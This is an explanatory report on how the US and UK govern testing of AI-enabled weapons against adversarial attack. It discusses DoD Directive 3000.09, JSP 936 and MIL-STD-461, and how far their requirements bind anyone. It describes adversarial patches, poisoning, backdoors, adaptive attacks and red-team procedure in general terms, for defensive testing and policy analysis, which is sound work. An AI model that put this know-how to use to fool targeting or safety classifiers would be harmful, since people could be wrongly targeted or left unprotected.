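# Defense guidance on testing AI-enabled weapons against adversarial attack

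## What adversarial attacks are and how weapons are tested

An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a machine-learning model's inputs, training data or software that makes the model fail or leak information. Such attacks concern armed forces because some weapons now use machine learning to help find, identify, track or engage targets. These weapons are AI-enabled whether or not a person approves each shot. Under DoD Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it. A munition that homes on radar emissions by fixed rules can meet this definition without any machine learning, while an AI-enabled weapon does not meet it if an operator makes every decision to engage.

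An opponent in war has good reason to look for ways to make such a model fail, so governments have to decide what a weapon must withstand before troops receive it. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which now also calls itself the Department of War, the UK Ministry of Defence and NATO have all issued documents relevant to that decision. Understanding them requires some knowledge of how learned models fail and how armed forces test equipment, two subjects that are rarely discussed together.

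### How an opponent makes a classifier fail

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a camera image, to one of several classes, such as "tank" or "truck". Developers supply labelled examples instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels. The trained model computes a score for each class from the image's pixel values and selects the class with the highest score. It is fairly dependable for images that resemble the training data, but it still returns an answer for images that do not. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a US National Academies study for the Air Force, states that models cannot robustly detect that an input lies outside the range of their training data.

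A simplified example with invented figures shows why a chosen change does more harm than a random one. Suppose the score for "tank" is a sum over 10,000 equally weighted pixels. Brightening a pixel raises the score for half of them and lowers it for the other half. If random noise moves each pixel one unit up or down, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about 100 units, the square root of 10,000. An attacker who knows how each pixel affects the score can move every pixel one unit in the harmful direction. This shifts the score by 10,000 units, although no pixel changes more than it did under random noise. Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes enough like a sum for the same effect to appear.

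On a battlefield, the enemy can rarely edit the pixels inside a weapon's camera but can alter the object in front of it. In the best-known demonstration, which the National Academies committee cites, Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues changed the surface of a stop sign, in one version with a few stickers, so that an image classifier labelled it a speed limit sign. A human driver would still have recognised it. An adversarial patch works on the same principle. It is a printed pattern, placed on or near an object, that pushes the classifier's scores towards the wrong answer. The stop sign experiment showed that physical attacks are possible, but it used a civilian object and a research model and did not measure how often any weapon would fail.

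Attacks like this one, which reach a trained model through the inputs it receives in use, are called evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the training data or the model before the weapon enters service. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) at Sandia National Laboratories, in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, add attacks that steal the model or its training data and attacks that misuse the model. NIST, the US standards institute, has a finer classification. Smith and colleagues also point to much cruder methods. An intruder with access to the weapon's software can swap the stored model for another one, or change the threshold at which the system acts, without knowing anything about machine learning.

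### Natural failures, decoys and attacks on the model

A classifier can also fail without an enemy's involvement. The National Academies committee gives the example of a model that is inaccurate in below-freezing weather because its training data had no images from such weather. Dirt on a sensor, slow changes in a landscape or an update to the sensor's software can have a similar effect. Nobody chooses when these natural failures occur, so testers can estimate their frequency by sampling weather, terrain and the state of the equipment.

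Countermeasures are enemy actions that degrade a weapon, and most predate machine learning. Jamming overwhelms a sensor or radio link with noise, and spoofing supplies a false signal. Decoys imitate a target, and camouflage hides the real one. These methods exploit the physics of the sensor or ambiguity in the image, so an inflatable tank may fool a human gunner as well as a classifier. An adversarial attack on the model is also a countermeasure, but it exploits patterns the model happened to learn. A patch that fools one classifier may not fool another, and a person may see only an odd sticker.

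A camouflage net can be both a classical countermeasure and an attack on the model if its pattern was computed to fool a known classifier. The committee's term "AI corruption" covers both deliberate and unintentional causes, from a server break-in to heavy fog. The broad term is convenient for an engineer who wants the system to keep working whatever the cause, but a tester has to separate the causes because they require different tests. Testers can find natural failures by sampling and can see the effect of classical countermeasures by using jammers and decoys on a test range. To test for an attack on the model, they have to search for an input that breaks it.

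The committee thought that traditional cyber threats often outweigh the new ones, and that strong cyber defense is the first line of protection against many, probably most, adversarial attacks. This argument is persuasive for poisoning and theft, which usually require access to data, software or at least the model's outputs. It is less persuasive for evasion in the field. The committee also noted that an enemy can still use camouflage, concealment or deception when the networks are secure.

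Backdoors are even harder to test for. They are a form of poisoning that leaves the model working normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. The committee called testing against all possible triggers intractable. It proposed that testers instead provoke a failure through a simulated backdoor and check whether a monitoring system detects it. This tests the monitor but does not show whether the model contains a backdoor.

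### Threat models and adaptive attacks

Before testing a weapon against an attack, testers need a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. One threat model might describe an enemy who wants tanks to go undetected, has captured a complete weapon and can study its AI model at leisure, and has paint and netting but no access to the training data. Another might describe an enemy who has only watched the weapon in action. The same weapon can pass a test under the second threat model and fail under the first, so a claim that a weapon is "robust" can't be tested until someone specifies the threat model.

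Smith and colleagues describe a procedure for a red team, a group of testers who play the opponent and look for ways to make the system fail. The team first agrees on the goal, the rules of engagement and the threat model. It then gathers information about the system, finds the points where someone could influence the learned component, and plans and carries out attacks. Finally, it works out what each successful attack would do to the mission and reports possible remedies. A misclassification that releases a munition is much more serious than one that a second sensor corrects.

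An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it must beat. Suppose developers add a filter that removes high-contrast patches from an image before it reaches the classifier. Testers rerun their old patches, and none works. They have learned that the filter stops patches made by people who did not know about it. An enemy who does know will try patterns that the filter lets through. Testers can get evidence about that enemy only if their red team also knows about the filter and has time to redesign its attack. That evidence becomes outdated as attacks change, and the committee expected attacks on AI to evolve rapidly, much as cyberattacks did in the early 2000s.

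### An example: 3,000 trials without a failure

In a hypothetical test, a team puts an AI-enabled weapon through 3,000 trials, drawn at random from the weather, terrain and targets that planners expect, and records no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3,000. Setting that probability at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

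The enemy then starts using a decoy in half of all engagements. The decoy works 40% of the time, so the weapon now fails in 20% of engagements, 200 times the upper bound from the trials. The team calculated that bound correctly, but it applies only to the conditions sampled in the trials, which included no decoy. Ten times as many trials of the same kind would have lowered the bound to 0.01% without changing the 20% failure rate.

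Testers who obtain the decoy can measure the 40% failure rate against it, but the enemy chooses how often to use it. An enemy who sees the decoy working will presumably use it every time, which raises the overall failure rate to 40%, or build a better one. Random sampling therefore cannot yield a single failure rate for a weapon whose opponent responds to it. Testers can report a failure rate under a stated threat model, but even that figure depends on how well the red team searched for attacks.

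### From requirement to fielding

Testing any system must include verification, which checks that developers built it to its specification, and validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. A classifier can pass verification and fail validation. For example, a contract might require 95% correct identifications on a set of images that includes no vehicles under camouflage nets. A model could meet that specification and still be useless against an army that hides its vehicles under nets.

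In the US system these checks fall into stages with different owners.

| Step | What happens | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Officials state what the weapon has to do | The military service that wants the weapon |
| Developmental testing | Testers look for faults during design and check the specification | Contractors, program offices and service test centers; the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets policy |
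| Operational testing | Typical users operate the weapon under realistic combat conditions, to show whether it is fit to field | The services' test organizations; the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees |
| Fielding decision | An official approves full production or deployment | The acquisition chain, not the testers |

The steps take years for a large program. The *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* gives the standard sequence as analysis of possible solutions, technology maturation, engineering development, and then production and use, with formal milestones along the way.

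Requirements are set before testing and limit what testers later look for. Until 2025, a council of senior officers validated the services' requirement documents through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a memo stamped 7 November, began to dismantle that system. It made each service responsible for its own requirements and directed the council to stop validating them as far as the law permits. Each service therefore largely decides whether a specification mentions adversarial attack. As the National Academies committee described it, testing against requirements uncovers an attack when performance drops below the required range. If no requirement covers performance under attack, a weapon can pass developmental testing without anyone having raised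 the possibility of an attack.

Developmental testing is nevertheless the natural stage at which to attack the model, since the developers and their data are available. Smith and colleagues write that assessors typically receive only documentation and the deployed system, and would do significantly better work with access to the training data and design decisions. Without that access, a red team may know less about the model than an enemy who has stolen it.

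Operational testing comes before full-rate production or deployment, and the first round traditionally uses weapons from a small initial production run, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). The services carry out the tests. DOT&E approves the test plans for major programs and assesses whether the testing was adequate. It also oversees live-fire testing, which examines how well a weapon destroys its target and survives being hit.

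In major programs, a milestone decision authority, usually the service's acquisition chief, decides whether to field a weapon, rather than either group of testers. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* shifts more of this power to "portfolio acquisition executives", who each run a group of related programs. These executives gain wider authority over requirements and acquisition decisions, and directly supervise professional staff, including testers. Smith and colleagues recommend the opposite arrangement for a red team, which they say should be independence from the development team so that unwelcome findings do not end anyone's career. As program leaders gain more control over testing, DOT&E becomes more important as an outside check.

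A single decision at the end of testing is also poorly suited to a learned component, because the model in service two years later may differ from the one that passed. A model that recognises vehicles needs retraining as new vehicles appear, and each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data.

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to drop every function that the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which reports on the same audit, says the order cut authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30; staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, partly because some programs had finished testing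 or ended.

Oversight is most limited in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and early fielding that skips much of the usual process. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, and its staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. They also described gaps in their expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault, but no confirmed case.

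## What makes a testing requirement operational

With fewer people to check each program, more depends on what the written rules oblige it to do. Three invented sentences show how much rules on the same subject can differ:

- AI-enabled weapons should be robust against adversarial attack.
- Before operational testing, the program manager must have an independent red team attack the model, and must send the team's report to the official who decides on fielding.
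- The weapon must correctly identify at least 90% of vehicles carrying patches that a red team designed in 30 days with a copy of the model. A program that misses this figure cannot enter full-rate production.

The sentence about robustness is aspirational. It describes a desirable quality, but two officials could look at the same test results and disagree in good faith about whether the weapon has it. The 90% rule is a performance threshold, a measured result that a system must reach before officials accept it. The red-team rule is a process requirement, which makes an activity mandatory without specifying a result.

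A requirement is operational to the extent that someone outside the program could check whether the program has met it, and the result has consequences. A threshold is therefore not operational if nobody runs the test. The red-team rule has no pass mark, but it is operational because an auditor can ask for the report and find out who received it.

### Five questions for any document

1. Does it bind a named party? "The program manager must" gives an auditor someone to ask. "The Department is committed to" does not.
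2. Does it name the threat? A duty to test "against adversarial attack" leaves the program free to pick the easiest attack. A full answer is a threat model.
3. Does it fix a method and a measure? The method is what testers do, and the measure is what they record, such as the share of vehicles the model misidentifies. A document can require a measurement without setting a pass mark.
4. Does failure stop or change anything? A bad result might block fielding, force a redesign or restrict where commanders may use the weapon. It might also just go into a file.
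5. Is there a record of its use? Test reports, audits and delayed programs can show that people applied a requirement.

A close reading of the text can settle most questions about whether a requirement is operational, but evidence that anyone uses it has to come from the programs themselves. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026), for example, used a structured reading of a British directive's requirements to examine the practical difficulties of carrying it out.

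A requirement that sets a pass percentage must also set the number of trials, or the program can decide how easy the test is. Suppose testers interpret "at least 90%" as at least nine successes in ten trials. A weapon with a true success rate of only 70% would pass that test about 15% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%, testers would need 29 successes in a row, or 45 successes in 46 trials. These figures assume independent trials against one fixed set of patches.

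### Ranks of documents and the force of verbs

Whether a US document is binding depends partly on its rank. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) lists five types of "issuance", the formal documents that carry department-wide policy. One, the administrative instruction, covers how headquarters and some agencies are run. The table compares the other four with the guidebooks and toolkits that contain much of the advice on testing AI.

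| Document | Contents | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Policy, responsibilities and delegated authority, without procedures; at most 12 pages, except for charters of offices | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary, with an exception for some charters |
| Instruction | Policy and responsibilities in one field; may include general procedures | The senior official for that field, such as an under secretary or the head of DOT&E |
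| Manual | Detailed procedures for carrying out a directive or instruction | The same officials, their principal deputies or certain other Senate-confirmed officials |
| Directive-type memorandum | Urgent policy or procedures; lapses after two years unless extended | Depends on the contents |
| Guidebook or toolkit | Advice, methods and examples | Not an issuance; the office that produces it |

The Secretary can also make policy through a signed memorandum outside this system. A guidebook has no binding force of its own, but it gains some if an issuance, order or contract requires a program to follow it.

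A directive may lack a test procedure because the drafting rules keep procedures out of directives, not necessarily because it is evasive. The Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances Standards* (2020) already left procedures to other types of issuance before the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. A test method would therefore appear in the instructions and manuals beneath the directive. If they contain no method either, the guidance has a real gap.

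A requirement's force also depends on its verb. The Department of War's *DoW Issuance Style Guide* (2025) uses "must" for a mandatory action, "will" for a required action in the future, and "may" for an optional one. "Should" is stronger than in everyday English, because it makes an action required unless there is a justifiable reason not to take it, but the definition does not name anyone who has to accept the reason. These meanings apply to issuances, so a "must" in a guidebook is not binding.

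The guide also advises writers not to use "ensure" to assign duties that nobody can measure. In its example, a director has to ensure that commanders submit reports on time, so success depends on the commanders, not the director. Similarly, a statement that an official "will ensure" that a weapon resists attack doesn't specify an action that would show whether the official performed the duty.

The UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publications (JSPs) combine binding rules and advice in two parts. Part 1 of *Management of radiation protection in defence (JSP 392)* (2011) contains direction that people must follow under statute or policy, and Part 2 contains guidance to help them comply. The ministry's *Management of health and safety in defence* uses the same division and adds that people "should" follow Part 2. The ministry's AI policy, JSP 936, also has two parts, so a sentence about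 adversarial testing would carry more weight in Part 1 than in Part 2.

### A requirement with numbers: MIL-STD-461

Outside AI, military equipment already has to pass tests with numerical limits. Radars and radio transmitters produce electromagnetic fields that can disrupt nearby electronics. The US military standard MIL-STD-461 limits how much interference equipment may emit and sets how much it must withstand. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Requirements for the Control of Electromagnetic Interference Characteristics of Subsystems and Equipment* (2026), replaced one from 2015. One of its tests, RS103, exposes equipment and its cables to an electric field to check whether the equipment keeps working.

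In the 2015 edition, the RS103 limit for equipment on the outside of an aircraft was 200 volts per meter. A steady radio wave of that strength carries about 106 watts per square meter, roughly a tenth of the power in direct sunlight. Laboratories can buy equipment that produces such fields, such as Rohde & Schwarz's *R&S®TS9981M A&D radiated immunity test system*, which reaches 200 volts per meter or more at a distance of one meter. According to *MIL-STD-461G RS103*, a page by the equipment supplier ATEC, the 2015 test applied to all the services between 30 megahertz and 18 gigahertz. From 2 to 30 megahertz, it applied to the Army and Navy and was optional for the others.

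The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-461E* (1999), an earlier edition, describes the procedure. Technicians use a signal that pulses 1,000 times a second and is on for half of each cycle. At the lowest frequency, they gradually raise the field to the limit. They then scan through the required frequencies, holding the field at the limit and watching the equipment for signs of malfunction. If the equipment malfunctions, they lower the field until it recovers, then raise the field again to find the level at which the fault begins.

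Laboratories also check their own apparatus. For RS101, a related test that uses magnetic fields, the Turkish metrology institute TÜBİTAK UME first measures a known field. If the reading is off by more than 3 decibels, a factor of about 1.4 in field strength, technicians stop and correct the test system. A red team is much harder to calibrate. Organizers could plant a known weakness and see whether the team finds it, but finding it would be weak evidence that the team can find other kinds.

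Equipment that malfunctions below the RS103 limit fails the test. The manufacturer can add shielding or filters and try again, or the program can seek a waiver. Officials who grant a waiver know the frequency and field strength at which the malfunction starts.

Most of the five questions have good answers for MIL-STD-461. For RS103, the 2026 edition has separate paragraphs on applicability, the limit, test equipment, setup, procedures and the presentation of data. Laboratory reports provide the record of use. The standard is weakest on whom it binds. A contractor must meet a military standard when its contract requires it, and according to the foreword, the purchasing office should consider making the requirements more or less severe to suit the platform and mission. The services have also fielded commercial products that had passed only industry tests.

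The comparison with AI has limits. Frequency and strength largely describe the electromagnetic field in an RS103 test, so technicians can work through the whole range in order. Adversarial patches vary in pattern, size, position and lighting, and cannot be ranked from mild to severe on a single scale. An enemy would also change its patches after a weapon passed a test, whereas a radar does not change its frequency because an aircraft passed one. Whether AI-enabled weapons should have numerical thresholds despite these differences is a separate dispute, but their testing requirements can follow MIL-STD-461 in stating clearly who must do what, under which conditions, and what counts as failure.

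### A requirement with only a principle

AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists five principles that the ministry's AI must align with, including reliability. On its own, the reliability principle binds the ministry as a whole but no particular person. It doesn't specify which enemy or attack the AI must withstand, what testers should measure, or what happens if the AI is unreliable.

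A classifier might identify 95% of vehicles in ordinary images and almost none when an enemy uses a certain patch. Its developers could reasonably call it reliable because it performs well on the images they expect, while a critic could reasonably call it unreliable because the enemy can defeat it at will. The principle could not settle the argument. It might help the critic raise the issue, but only a more specific rule can require a test. JSP 936 also has rules on governance, security and assurance, which need separate examination.

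### Three hard cases

A requirement can be binding without defining an adequate test, as in "The program manager must test the weapon against adversarial attack." A manager could comply by testing the weapon for an afternoon with adversarial patches from an old research paper. The requirement is stronger if an outside reviewer, such as DOT&E, can reject a weak plan and insist on a better attack, even though the rule does not describe one. The quality of the test then depends on the reviewer's expertise and staff.

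A testing method can also be precise without being required. A guidebook might describe an attack in enough detail for any competent team to repeat it, and every program could still ignore it. The guidebook matters because a contract can make its method compulsory, as contracts do with MIL-STD-461, but until then the method is optional. Evidence that programs had adopted it voluntarily would show that it was influential, but not that it was binding.

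A classified program document might require a weapon to identify 85% of vehicles under a particular attack. There is good reason to hide this figure, since an enemy could learn from it which attacks the testers had considered and how often they worked. The requirement may be fully operational for the officials and contractors who can read it, but outsiders cannot tell whether it exists and should treat its existence as unknown.

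Public documents can reduce this uncertainty. The Department of War lists its classified issuances by number, and by title where the title is unclassified, so outsiders know that they exist. A program's requirements document is not an issuance and does not have to appear on that list. If a public instruction required every program to set a figure for performance under attack, outsiders would know that each program was supposed to have one. Cleared auditors could then report how many programs had set one, without publishing the figures. Guidance can also be unavailable to outsiders. *Supporting Resources*, a page for a discussion tool developed with the UK's defense laboratory, describes Part 2 of JSP 936 as a toolkit for assessing ethical risk that is not available to the public.

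### Changing behavior without a number

One reason to count some process requirements as operational is that people often change what they do without having a number to meet. A manager who has to write down a threat model must decide whether an enemy could capture the weapon and study it. Developers who expect a red team may fix weaknesses before it arrives. A numerical target can even do harm if developers tune a model to the patches in the test and neglect all the others. This reasoning does not establish that any particular process has worked.

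After the UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, each of its major organizations appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with its AI principles, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The appointments are a visible change and give auditors a named person to question, but they are weak evidence about testing, because an organization can fill the post without testing any model against adversarial attack.

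Better evidence would connect the process to a decision about a weapon. Suppose a red team reports that a patch hides vehicles from a classifier, and the developers respond by adding a second sensor. The team then tries an adaptive attack on the new design and succeeds less often. Records of this sequence would show that the test led to a safer design, although the developers might have run such a test without a rule requiring it. A researcher could separate the effect of the rule from ordinary good practice by comparing programs before and after the rule took effect, or by comparing programs under the rule with similar exempt programs.

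Much of this evidence would be classified, but auditors could count how often red-team findings led to a redesign, restriction or delay and publish the total without revealing the weaknesses. If the total were zero, the auditors would have to read the reports to learn whether the weapons were sound, the attacks were weak or officials had ignored the results.

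## Adaptive adversaries in DoD Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 has set US policy on autonomy in weapons since November 2012. The original version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2012), already required testing against an enemy who adapts. The version that replaced it on 25 January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), added rules for AI, including a requirement to design weapons that can withstand adversarial attacks.

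The testing rules cover semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone whose classifier proposes targets for an operator to approve therefore needs the same kinds of test as a drone that selects its own targets. The directive's best-known rule, which requires a review by senior officials, applies to a much narrower range of weapons.

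Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision grew from 15 pages to 24, and that experts thought it made the review process clearer without adding major new limits. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) also found no radical change and called the policy inadequate. Both assessments concern how freely the department may build autonomous weapons. The changes related to adversarial attack are more substantial.

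| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy | "Adaptive adversaries" | Adaptive adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| What testing achieves | It "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | It will provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| AI | No separate rules | Services design for resilience against adversarial attacks and spoofing, and test whether the AI is robust |
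| Reprogramming | No rule | Tests must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data |
| Thresholds | No mention | Research priorities include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability |
| New enemy countermeasures | No specific rule | A modified weapon may need a new senior review |
| Urgent waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception |

### Realistic and practicable countermeasures

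The glossary defines neither "adaptive adversary" nor "countermeasure". In ordinary usage, an adaptive adversary is an enemy who notices what a weapon does and changes tactics. That covers more than adaptive attacks on a model. Soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise are adaptive if they learn to park their tanks under trees. A program could run that exercise and claim to have met the clause even if no one had attacked the model.

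The words "realistic and practicable", added in 2023, sensibly spare a program from testing against an enemy who edits individual pixels inside the weapon's camera. But a program can also use them to resist other tests. Suppose a red team wants to design patches using a full copy of the classifier. The program manager might object that the model is classified, so no enemy could practicably do the same. The red team might reply that some munitions fail to explode and the enemy will collect them. The directive does not specify who settles this disagreement. DOT&E can insist on the harder test when it approves the operational test plan, but only for major programs and others on its oversight list.

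The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" more accurately reflects what testing can achieve, since no finite number of trials can guarantee a weapon's behavior. But the new wording does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. By the rule of three, 30 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, and 300 give about 1%. A program could present either result as sufficient, and both would apply only to the countermeasures tested.

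### Resilience against adversarial attacks

The directive mentions adversarial attacks by name in only one paragraph, 2.9.b(4), among the duties of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. For any weapon with AI capabilities, these organizations must use "robust AI", which must cope with real conditions and hold up "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". The glossary's definition of robust AI comes from the department's 2022 Responsible AI strategy, and the glossary has no entry for adversarial attacks.

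The paragraph identifies officials whom an auditor can question. It also identifies the threat, but too broadly to serve as a threat model, because it does not specify whether the attacker has a copy of the model, has access to the training data or can only change how physical objects look, for example with paint. The paragraph imposes a duty to design, and the corresponding duty to test is in Section 3 of the directive, which requires developmental and operational testing to establish that the AI is "robust according to design requirements".

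Much therefore depends on whether those requirements mention an enemy. The two provisions are better read together, so that a service that must design for resilience against attack must also address attack in its requirements. Even then, a service could write only that the model "must be resilient to adversarial patches." Its testers would know what to try but would have no figure to compare the result with.

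NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. This is correct if a protocol means a method, but Section 3 does require AI testing, regardless of how the department buys the weapon or whether the Pentagon's central test offices oversee it. So middle-tier programs, the fast route that worried DOT&E's staff, have the same duties as large ones, even where no outside office checks their work.

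Section 3 also requires repeated cyber testing to verify that a weapon can survive in contested cyberspace. Such tests may expose ways for an intruder to swap the model or corrupt its data, but they would not show whether a pattern painted on a truck fools the classifier.

### Rapid reprogramming

The 2023 directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms "on new input data". For a learned model, this would usually mean retraining. Of all the testing rules, this one comes closest to addressing attacks that testers did not try but that the weapon will face after passing its tests.

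Suppose an enemy introduces a new patch every 60 days, and each patch works until the developers have collected images of it, retrained the model, tested the update and sent it to the troops. If these steps take 15 days, the weapon is vulnerable a quarter of the time. If they take 60 days or more, it is always vulnerable. Testers could measure the delay in an exercise by giving the developers an unfamiliar patch and timing their response. The directive requires evidence of speed but sets no maximum delay.

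A team rushing to update a model may accept poisoned images along with genuine ones, or release an update that handles the new patch but no longer handles an old one. After initial operational testing, changes to a weapon must undergo "appropriate" further testing to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. That wording does not clearly require testers to repeat earlier adversarial attacks on the updated model. DOT&E can direct additional tests when an update creates a new operating state, which the glossary defines as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status. Retraining may change a classifier's outputs without creating a new operating state.

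The services must also monitor fielded weapons for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing, so that they keep "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will avoid unintended engagements and "resist interference by unauthorized parties". An enemy's new adversarial patch could reasonably count as such a change, but it would lead to more testing only if someone noticed it.

### When a fooled weapon has failed

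Both versions of the directive define failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as intended. Both include enemy action among the causes, listing cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and other countermeasures. Under this definition, a weapon deceived by an adversarial patch has failed even if every component worked as its designers expected, and a contractor could not excuse the poor result by blaming the enemy's deception.

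The 2023 revision of DoD Directive 3000.09 added an explanation of what it means to minimize failure. Programs must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but they do not have to seek the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

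Under this definition, a missed target, such as a tank hidden by a patch, matters only because it may prevent the weapon from meeting its mission objectives. The definition is mainly concerned with unintended engagements, which an attacker can cause with a pattern that makes an ambulance look like a tank. Testers would need to report the two error rates separately, since a weapon that rarely misses tanks but often mistakes ambulances for them could still score well on a single measure of accuracy. The directive doesn't set an acceptable level for either error.

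An enemy might have reasons to provoke the more serious error. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Gallego of Arizona (2026) warned that foreign adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents deliberately, because the United States might lose access, basing or overflight rights as a result. The letter does not document a case of this, but a red team that concentrated on helping tanks hide could easily overlook an attacker's goal of provoking incidents.

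### Who has to set the measures

The 2023 text divides responsibility for turning these general duties into standards and tests.

| Official | Task |
|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Oversees standards and metrics for developmental testing, research priorities that include minimum thresholds, and "concrete, testable requirements" for non-AI elements |
| CDAO | Issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, and policy on requirements and testability for AI-enabled systems |
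| Research under secretary and CDAO together | Formulate concrete, testable requirements for putting the AI ethical principles and the Responsible AI strategy into practice |
| DOT&E | Oversees standards for operational testing and evaluates whether weapons under its oversight have met them, including under potential adversary action |
| Military departments, Special Operations Command and defense agencies | Design and test the weapons |

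The provision on thresholds only makes them a research priority. Paragraph 2.3.b puts the research under secretary in charge of setting science and research priorities, "including" new testing methods and the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The under secretary has no deadline for setting the thresholds and no duty to publish them, and no rule forbids fielding a weapon before they exist. A threshold could cover performance under adversarial attack, but the provision does not specify this.

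The next paragraph mandates concrete, testable requirements for all *non-AI* elements of a weapon, such as the turning speed of a camera mount. The classifier that processes the camera's images comes under the joint task with CDAO, which starts from five ethical principles. The principle most relevant to attack, "Reliable", requires that the safety, security and effectiveness of AI be tested within its defined uses. Before testers can apply that principle, officials have to turn it into a specific requirement, such as one about patches on vehicles.

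CDAO has specialist knowledge of AI, and nobody can specify a learned model's response to every image as an engineer specifies a motor's speed. These are reasons for CDAO to write the AI requirements, but they do not explain why the requirements should begin with ethical principles when the directive already names adversarial attacks as a design problem.

The 2012 directive had the acquisition under secretary oversee the "establishment and enforcement" of standards for testing, safety and reliability. The corresponding paragraph in the 2023 version makes the research under secretary responsible for establishing standards and adds "evaluation metrics", but it no longer mentions enforcement. DOT&E still judges the programs it oversees, and senior officials can still reject some autonomous weapons.

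### The senior review

Under the senior review, three officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A working group that includes representatives of CDAO and DOT&E supports these officials.

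Before development, the officials verify that plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". Testing standards must match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of outside interference. Before fielding, the officials verify that testing *assesses* the weapon's performance under such conditions. Read literally, this item requires only a completed assessment, however badly the weapon performed. The item on reprogramming is stricter, because testing must have *demonstrated* that developers can correct unintended behavior in time. The officials can refuse a weapon with poor results, and presumably would, but the directive leaves them to decide what counts as passing.

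Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only materiel, meaning equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
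- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters especially for AI because it depends on how the department intends to use a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Altius drones, made by the US company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision to engage. A drone used this way would not need senior review, but the same drone with the same classifier could need it if the department intended to let it select targets.

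An operator also protects against some attacks on the classifier better than others. If a pattern makes an ambulance look like a tank to the classifier, an operator who sees the image may notice the mistake and refuse to fire. But if a patch hides a tank, the classifier never flags it as a target, so the operator has nothing to correct. Exempting semi-autonomous weapons therefore makes less sense for deciding which classifiers most need adversarial testing than it does for controlling unintended engagements, though Section 3 still requires exempt weapons to be robust.

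The boundary is uncertain in places. A Just Security article discusses whether an operator can select "any armored vehicle" as a target group. Under the 2023 glossary, a general class of targets does not qualify. The article also describes a harder case, in which a drone swarm is sent to attack a particular tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones search for individual tanks, their software has to determine which vehicles belonged to the original group. Decoys and patches could influence that determination after the operator has made the only human selection.

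### When the enemy changes its methods

A modified autonomous weapon needs both senior approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so substantially from those of the approved version that it falls outside the scope of the approval. The 2012 text had no equivalent provision. To apply the new one, officials need to know which countermeasures the earlier reviewers expected. The provision therefore depends on at least a rough threat model, although the list of matters to verify does not include a written one.

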